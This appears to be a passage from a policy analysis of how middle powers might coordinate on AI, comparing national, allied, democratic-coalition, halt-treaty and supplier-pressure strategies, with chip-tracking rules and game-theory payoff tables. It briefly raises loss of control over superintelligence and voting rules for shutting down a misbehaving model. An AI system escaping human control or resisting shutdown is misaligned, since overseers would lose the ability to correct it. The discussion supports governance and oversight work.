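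Britain's government has promised less. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She offered lessons from the AI Security Institute's testing, which Britain can share easily.

| Proposal | What members would pool | Commitments so far |
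|---|---|---|
| Carney's coalitions | Different things with each partner, including testing methods and defence purchasing | The Canadian agreements above |
| Brookings | Computing power, training runs, data, testing and purchasing | None to the coalition, though Noetra exists |
| Chatham House | Spare computing power, cloud purchasing and open-source development | No shared system, though Britain has a national fund |

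The proposals leave open what to do with chokepoints, such as ASML's lithography machines or South Korea's high-bandwidth memory. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, considers them valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. In that case, Washington would have the means and the motive to restrict access to those models, so a country would want to supply something the United States could not easily do without.

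Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but warns that members should not use it as leverage, because that would provoke a confrontation. It thinks Washington might respond even to a friendly coalition with tariffs, licence conditions on chips or pressure through security ties. The two positions are partly compatible, because a supplier that never makes threats can still be too valuable to cut off. But if American officials are certain that the coalition will never restrict supplies, they have less reason to fear its reaction to cutting off one of its members.

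### What sovereign AI spending buys

Public spending on sovereign AI remains small beside private American investment. When the EU announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, it hoped to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, offering up to €10 billion in EU and national money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares the €30 billion total, about $35 billion at the exchange rate it uses, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The EU total is about 5 percent of the American figure, and the EU would spread it over several years.

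Canada's position is similar. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta plans to invest C$13 billion in one data centre in Alberta. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told the think tank that the "real digital divide" is between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one.

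Much of the money for sovereign AI also goes to American suppliers. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Mistral, France's best-known developer, relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent of the European cloud market, while European companies held about 15 percent.

Chips already in a local data centre will generally keep working after a ban on new sales, like the compressors already in European factories in 1982, so they give a government some protection against a cut-off. British Progress's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain have enough computing power under its own control to keep critical public, scientific and security systems running if foreign models become unavailable.

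Governments have much more money to spend as customers than as investors. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services each year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the maximum public contribution to the gigafactories. Most public purchasing pays for things such as roads and medicines, so far less than the total is available for AI. Still, a firm order can help a company borrow and build. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also recommends shared purchasing, along with common standards and verification, because single countries are too small as markets.

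As a first step, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 that would have public bodies consider factors other than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases. A stronger rule would have to comply with international trade law, which limits discrimination against foreign suppliers but makes exceptions for security.

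### Bargaining power without a substitute

Middle powers can improve their bargaining position by having an alternative that makes losing access to American models less painful, even if it is not as good as the best of those models. The hypothetical figures below show the annual value to a country of an American model and of the best available alternative.

| Situation | American model | Best alternative | Loss if cut off |
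|---|---|---|---|
| Before the country joins a coalition | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The coalition improves the alternative | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| American models then improve faster | 200 | 90 | 110 |

In the second row, the country still prefers the American model but would give up less to keep it, so in Putnam's terms the cost of no agreement has fallen. In the third row, the coalition's system is better than ever, but the country is more dependent than at the start. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and a coalition's value as a fallback depends heavily on how that gap changes. Free Chinese models already narrow it, so a coalition can add value partly by providing trusted control over the system that runs them.

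The EU has the most bargaining power of these groups because it already has a large market and binding rules, but its clearest successes have been with companies. American developers signed the code of practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI both discussed access to their cybersecurity models with the Commission. The American government still banned foreign access in June. European governments also depend on American military protection, which makes it harder for them to use the AI Act in a dispute with Washington.

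There is no sign that a middle-power coalition has won a concession from the American government. Britain recovered its early access to frontier models in October 2026, two days before it announced the renewed partnership with Canada, but reports describe a bilateral settlement of that dispute. Brussels supported the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea did not jointly threaten to withhold equipment or memory. Such a threat would be risky because their companies also rely on American technology.

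Allies cannot achieve some goals without the great powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global safeguards against loss of control over AI, but says this would need the support of the United States and China. A fallback model would protect British hospitals if their access to AI were cut off, but it would not limit what an American or Chinese developer could build.

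The planned alternatives will also take years. The EU's first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and Noetra aims to have its robotics model around fiscal year 2030. Until then, members' bargaining power will have to come mostly from the markets, factories and testing skills they already have.

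## Proposals for a coalition to control the most advanced AI

The coalitions described so far mostly try to control supplies or agree on tests. Some researchers and executives want an arrangement that settles who may build the most advanced AI, or whether anyone may. Their proposals cover five strategies, which differ most in who must take part.

| Strategy | Who must take part | Who would decide |
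|---|---|---|
| American national project | The US government and American developers | Washington |
| Allied project | The United States, its main allies and leading companies | The participating governments, led by the United States |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies that make or buy advanced chips | Each member, in coordination with the others |
| Halt | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | A council that starts with the United States and China |
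| Middle-power pressure | Countries that supply the chip industry | The suppliers, by setting conditions for both great powers |

### An American project for sole control

In a national project, the US government would race to develop superintelligence and then use it to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reconstructed this plan from the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants to halt frontier development, so theirs is an opponent's version. The argument runs roughly as follows:

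1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, and it will give its owner power over everyone else.
2. The United States is ahead and can stay ahead.
3. A single government project can guard its models against theft and apply the same safeguards throughout.
4. Washington can turn its lead into lasting control without starting a war, losing control of the AI or becoming a tyranny.

Barnett and Scher largely accept the third premise and rate the risk of misuse as low, but they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They count seven challenges the project would have to overcome, from keeping the lead to avoiding a power grab at home. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of overcoming each one, it would overcome all seven less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The challenges are not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but the plan has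 little room for failure.

Allies would have no vote in a project controlled by one government, even though it would run on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Defenders can reply that a Chinese superintelligence would be worse for those allies, and that one government can act faster than a committee. But excluding capable allies may not stop them from building their own systems. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the McMahon Act cut off its access to American nuclear research.

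In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). American policy at the time was far from a national project. Under the accord's terms, as Basu (2026) summarized them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

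### Reassuring rivals before they attack

If a rival expected an American project to succeed, it might attack before that happened. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could lower that risk. They focus on a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that AI will provide one, because a country with such an advantage would have to be nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But a government that fears a rival will gain one might still prefer a war now to being defenceless later.

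Patell and Guest therefore want the United States to consider a strategy of restraint, which means convincing rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. They do not claim this is the best option. The United States could also preserve a balance of AI capabilities, or not build superintelligence at all.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much reassurance might be enough to keep a rival from attacking. The rival's leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 30, and they are certain that a war would stop the American project. Attacking benefits them only if the chance of domination is above 30 percent. Suppose they give even odds to each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it against them. The chance of domination is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5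 percent, so they do not attack.

If they become certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the chance rises to 50 percent and war looks worthwhile. Washington could still prevent war by persuading them that the chance of American aggression is below 30 percent.

AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties would no longer matter to it. American aims could also change, through an election or because overwhelming power tempts the people who hold it. These two problems weaken most of the signals that Patell and Guest consider.

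| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Cost paid now | Spending money to show good faith | An aggressive government would gladly pay it too, to avoid an attack |
| Deposit | Assets that the United States loses if it breaks its promise | The deposit must be worth more than the gains from aggression |
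| Technical limit | AI that cannot or will not help to dominate other countries | Developers cannot yet guarantee this, and rivals could not easily check it |

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures because none would be enough alone. For example, developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, while diplomats could meet regularly with their counterparts to renew the promise to respect it. Requiring the United States to get its allies' approval for the most dangerous uses of AI could strengthen that promise, because a president could not then break it alone. However, a rival might doubt that the allies would dare to refuse.

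### A joint project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies. The partners would build very large shared data centres and train frontier models in them.

He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the largest companies and states could pay for that, so he thinks Western countries' realistic options are private, national and allied projects. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

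| Desired quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Part of the case for including allies has weakened since he wrote. He expected the US government to want help with the cost, but the largest American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year without allied money.

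Belfield's claim that allies hold inputs Washington needs is stronger, because the United States still relies on ASML, TSMC and South Korean memory makers. He also lists British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia, but these are easier to replace or hire away. Washington already buys all of these inputs, so allies would have to be willing to stop selling them to gain a vote.

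Belfield thinks excluded allies might have a credible alternative in a joint project without the United States. It could combine East Asian and Dutch chip technology with British and Canadian talent. He mentions, as a possible starting point, a reported European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is €14–20 billion a year, a small fraction of what the American companies spend.

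The rival project would also need replacements for Nvidia's chip designs and for the American parts in ASML's machines. Belfield himself calls the project "very much a second-best alternative" and doubts that East Asian allies could do without American protection. Withholding supplies could slow an American project long before the allies had a comparable one, but it would also help China catch up.

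Belfield expects a joint project to be safer because it would put frontier training in one place and several governments in charge. In the same paper, he describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. This would give each partner a veto, so one cautious government could prevent a new run. A joint project would need a different voting rule for shutting down a model that misbehaves, because requiring every government to agree would let one reckless government keep it running.

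The closest precedent Belfield gives is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology, contracts and aircraft partly according to how much they paid. He acknowledges that it ran badly over budget and schedule. The programme also shows how much power the leader of a joint project can keep. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, which made parts for the aircraft, because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system.

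### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants democracies to share the supplies for AI without merging their projects. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a "global coalition" on these grounds:

1. AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.
2. Authoritarian governments could use it to make repression far deeper, and perhaps permanent.
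3. Advanced chips largely determine who leads in AI, and democracies control their supply.
4. By sharing chips among themselves and denying them to rivals, democracies can keep their lead and make other countries want to join.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives evidence for the third premise. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

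Yet the same document puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead, a fairly small lead despite Nvidia's 25-fold advantage in production. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chips may also matter less than the third premise implies. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, which is a reason to be careful with its explanation.

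Amodei says that each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", but this conflicts with his praise for the MATCH Act, which could override Dutch and Japanese decisions about exports. Members would share chips, chip-making equipment and AI defences, but he does not explicitly promise them access to the best American models. The ban on foreign access to his own company's models that month showed why allies might want such a promise.

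Jordan Ryan (2026) raises a different objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. A closed group cannot inspect AI development in countries outside it, and those countries have little reason to obey rules they did not help to write. Developing countries, which often have weak cyber defences and overstretched hospitals, appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan notes that in the nuclear age, rival states also joined a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency.

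Ryan considers the objection that inspections may not work for biological and cyber risks. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin that work. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. But the United States has rejected centralised international control of AI, and such a body could do little about American developers without American consent.

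Amodei can answer part of Ryan's objection. His coalition would start with democracies but admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added a plan to slow AI development so that safety work could keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says Washington should seek this coordination with China while keeping its export controls. These additions give China a role but do less for the poorer countries that concern Ryan.

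### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's researchers would stop the race entirely. They set out a draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their case has four main premises:

1. Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, and companies may build it before anyone finds out.
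2. Even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.
3. A halt must cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.
4. Together, the United States and China have enough influence to bring in other countries or restrain them.

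The first premise also counts against the strategies already described, because putting several governments in charge of a project does not make it safe if none of them knows how to control what it builds.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other powerful states, or states with "specific leverage over AI development", but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A separate technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections.

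| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² computing operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty would forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing AI. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods produce more capable AI with the same number of operations.

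Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a training run would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret, but could not easily train a banned model.

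For verification, governments would first find existing chips, using company records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would then track every new chip from the factory. Finally, inspectors with physical access to data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, until developers had built tamper-resistant controls into the chips.

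Allied suppliers matter most for the tracking. TSMC knows how many advanced processors it makes, South Korean companies know how much high-bandwidth memory they ship, and ASML knows which factories have its machines. A country that refused to join could not easily build new data centres without these companies. The companies' governments could enforce the halt by refusing export licences, which would be less risky than sabotage or military action.

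Taiwan would be an awkward participant. Inspectors would need access to its factories, but China would hold half the seats on the first council and refuses to deal with Taiwan's government as an equal.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and that careful developers can make it safe. The MIRI plan addresses the worry about authoritarian states better than a unilateral pause would, since China would have to stop too. It does not resolve the two sides' disagreement about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the plan, and that new methods of developing AI could make its limits less effective. The second concession matters more if Amodei is right that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically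 sped up progress since the summer of 2026.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses political will by citing rivals who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But the enemy in those cases was already attacking or plainly dangerous. MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and not external in the same way, but expects it to become clearer.

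### When pausing serves a country's own interest

Critics of a halt often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a game in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk that the winner loses control of its AI and ruins both countries. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down. Pausing in this model is milder than MIRI's halt, because a state that pauses can still win.

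If there is no catastrophe, the winner receives a payoff of 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be far larger than 1.

A pause is hardest to achieve when the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and neither has much doubt about the technology. A state that races against a paused rival then wins 82 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The table gives one state's payoffs for three values of *C*.

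| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both race or both pause |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right, because each state does better by racing, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. When *C* is 5, each state does best by copying the other, so the result depends on trust. When *C* is 10, racing is too dangerous even if the other state races.

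The switching point comes from a formula. If the rival pauses, a state should pause when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *s* is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice (0.5), and *B* measures how much speed racing adds (1.5). The result is (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59. A state that trusts its rival to pause should therefore pause too if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A similar formula for a state whose rival races gives a threshold of 8.86.

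Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder, consistent with an earlier model of AI races. That applies to allies that could build superintelligence themselves. Allies that only supply the industry could instead change the payoffs for the two main players. Roussel and colleagues do not calculate this effect, but their formulas allow a rough estimate.

| Change to the hardest case | Pause pays if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pause pays even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
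|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| The loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Suppliers halve the speed that racing adds | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Suppliers could bring about the last change by cutting off any state that raced. In this example, that would protect a pause against mistrust better than sharing the benefits would. But the threat would have to apply to both states, and the suppliers would have to carry it out quickly.

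The same formulas only partly support Anthropic's argument that an American lead improves the prospects for cooperation. A lead helps if both governments greatly fear a catastrophe but hinders cooperation if they are only moderately worried. Suppose the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A mutual pause is then possible only if *C* is at least 2.79, because the state behind has more to gain from racing. Once *C* reaches 4.31, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival does best to pause too.

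Leaders' beliefs about *C* are hard to establish. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert letters, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and American polls are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

The model also treats the race as a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed continuously. The companies share a risk of disaster that grows as AI gets further ahead of safety work. They race if the risk is low, can sustain either racing or restraint if it is intermediate, and cannot sustain racing if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival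 reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, in which case inspections would help preserve a pause as well as detect violations.

### Pressure from middle powers

Countries that supply the chip industry could also refuse to supply either great power unless it accepted limits on superintelligence. Belfield's argument about withholding supplies is close to this strategy, although his aim is to win allies a place in an American project. To succeed, the suppliers would need products that neither great power could soon replace. They would also have to act together, put comparable pressure on both sides, and survive any retaliation.

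They do have such products, at least for several years. The hardest condition to meet is putting comparable pressure on the United States and China. China already does without ASML's EUV machines, so the Dutch government can threaten to withhold only older machines, parts and servicing. It could do much more damage to the United States, which would help China. Suppliers could offer China more trade in return for accepting limits, but Washington could use its extraterritorial rules to block many of those sales. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also be threatening the United States, which protects them.

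A less risky approach is to ask for a role in making the rules. The Dutch government has the "specific leverage" that could qualify a state for MIRI's council, and it could offer to track ASML's machines in return for a seat. This would give it influence over a halt if the great powers already wanted one, but probably not enough to persuade them to agree to it.

### Where the strategies conflict

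All five strategies depend on the same few suppliers, but ask different things of them.

| Strategy | What chip suppliers would do | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| American national project | Supply the United States and refuse China | Payment and protection, but no vote |
| Allied project | Supply shared data centres | A vote and access to the models |
| Coalition of democracies | Sell freely to members and refuse rivals | Chips, equipment and joint defence |
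| Halt | Report every advanced chip and supply only monitored sites | Less danger from superintelligence, and perhaps a council seat |
| Middle-power pressure | Refuse either great power that rejects limits | Influence over both |

The United States cannot promise its allies a veto and also keep sole control, so a national project and an allied one are incompatible. If it started with a national project, it would have less reason to offer allies a vote once that project had the chips and machines it needed.

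An allied project would conflict with a halt because it would need far more computation than the halt would allow. Belfield's 2030 training run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 200,000 times MIRI's limit. A government could not pursue both at once, but it could support a halt first and a joint project decades later, after researchers had solved the control problem.

A coalition of democracies is easier to combine with limited Chinese cooperation than with a full halt. The United States can exchange warnings about AI accidents with China while the Netherlands refuses to sell China EUV machines. Under a full halt, China would have to open its data centres to inspectors from countries that still denied it chips. The aims also differ, since Anthropic wants democracies to gain a lead of up to two years, whereas Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

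Middle-power pressure fits well with a halt, because both need suppliers to refuse to supply anyone who exceeds the limits. It conflicts with the three strategies that rely on steady supplies to the United States. A Dutch government that had threatened to cut off American chipmakers would be a poor candidate for a joint project, and Washington might fund a replacement for ASML.

Most of these strategies would benefit from better records of where advanced chips are. Belfield proposes a chip registry, MIRI wants to track new chips from the factory, and Anthropic wants to stop chip smuggling. Governments could start a registry before choosing a strategy, but they would soon have to decide who could read it. The registry would help a coalition of democracies keep chips away from China, but in a halt, Chinese inspectors would need to see it too.
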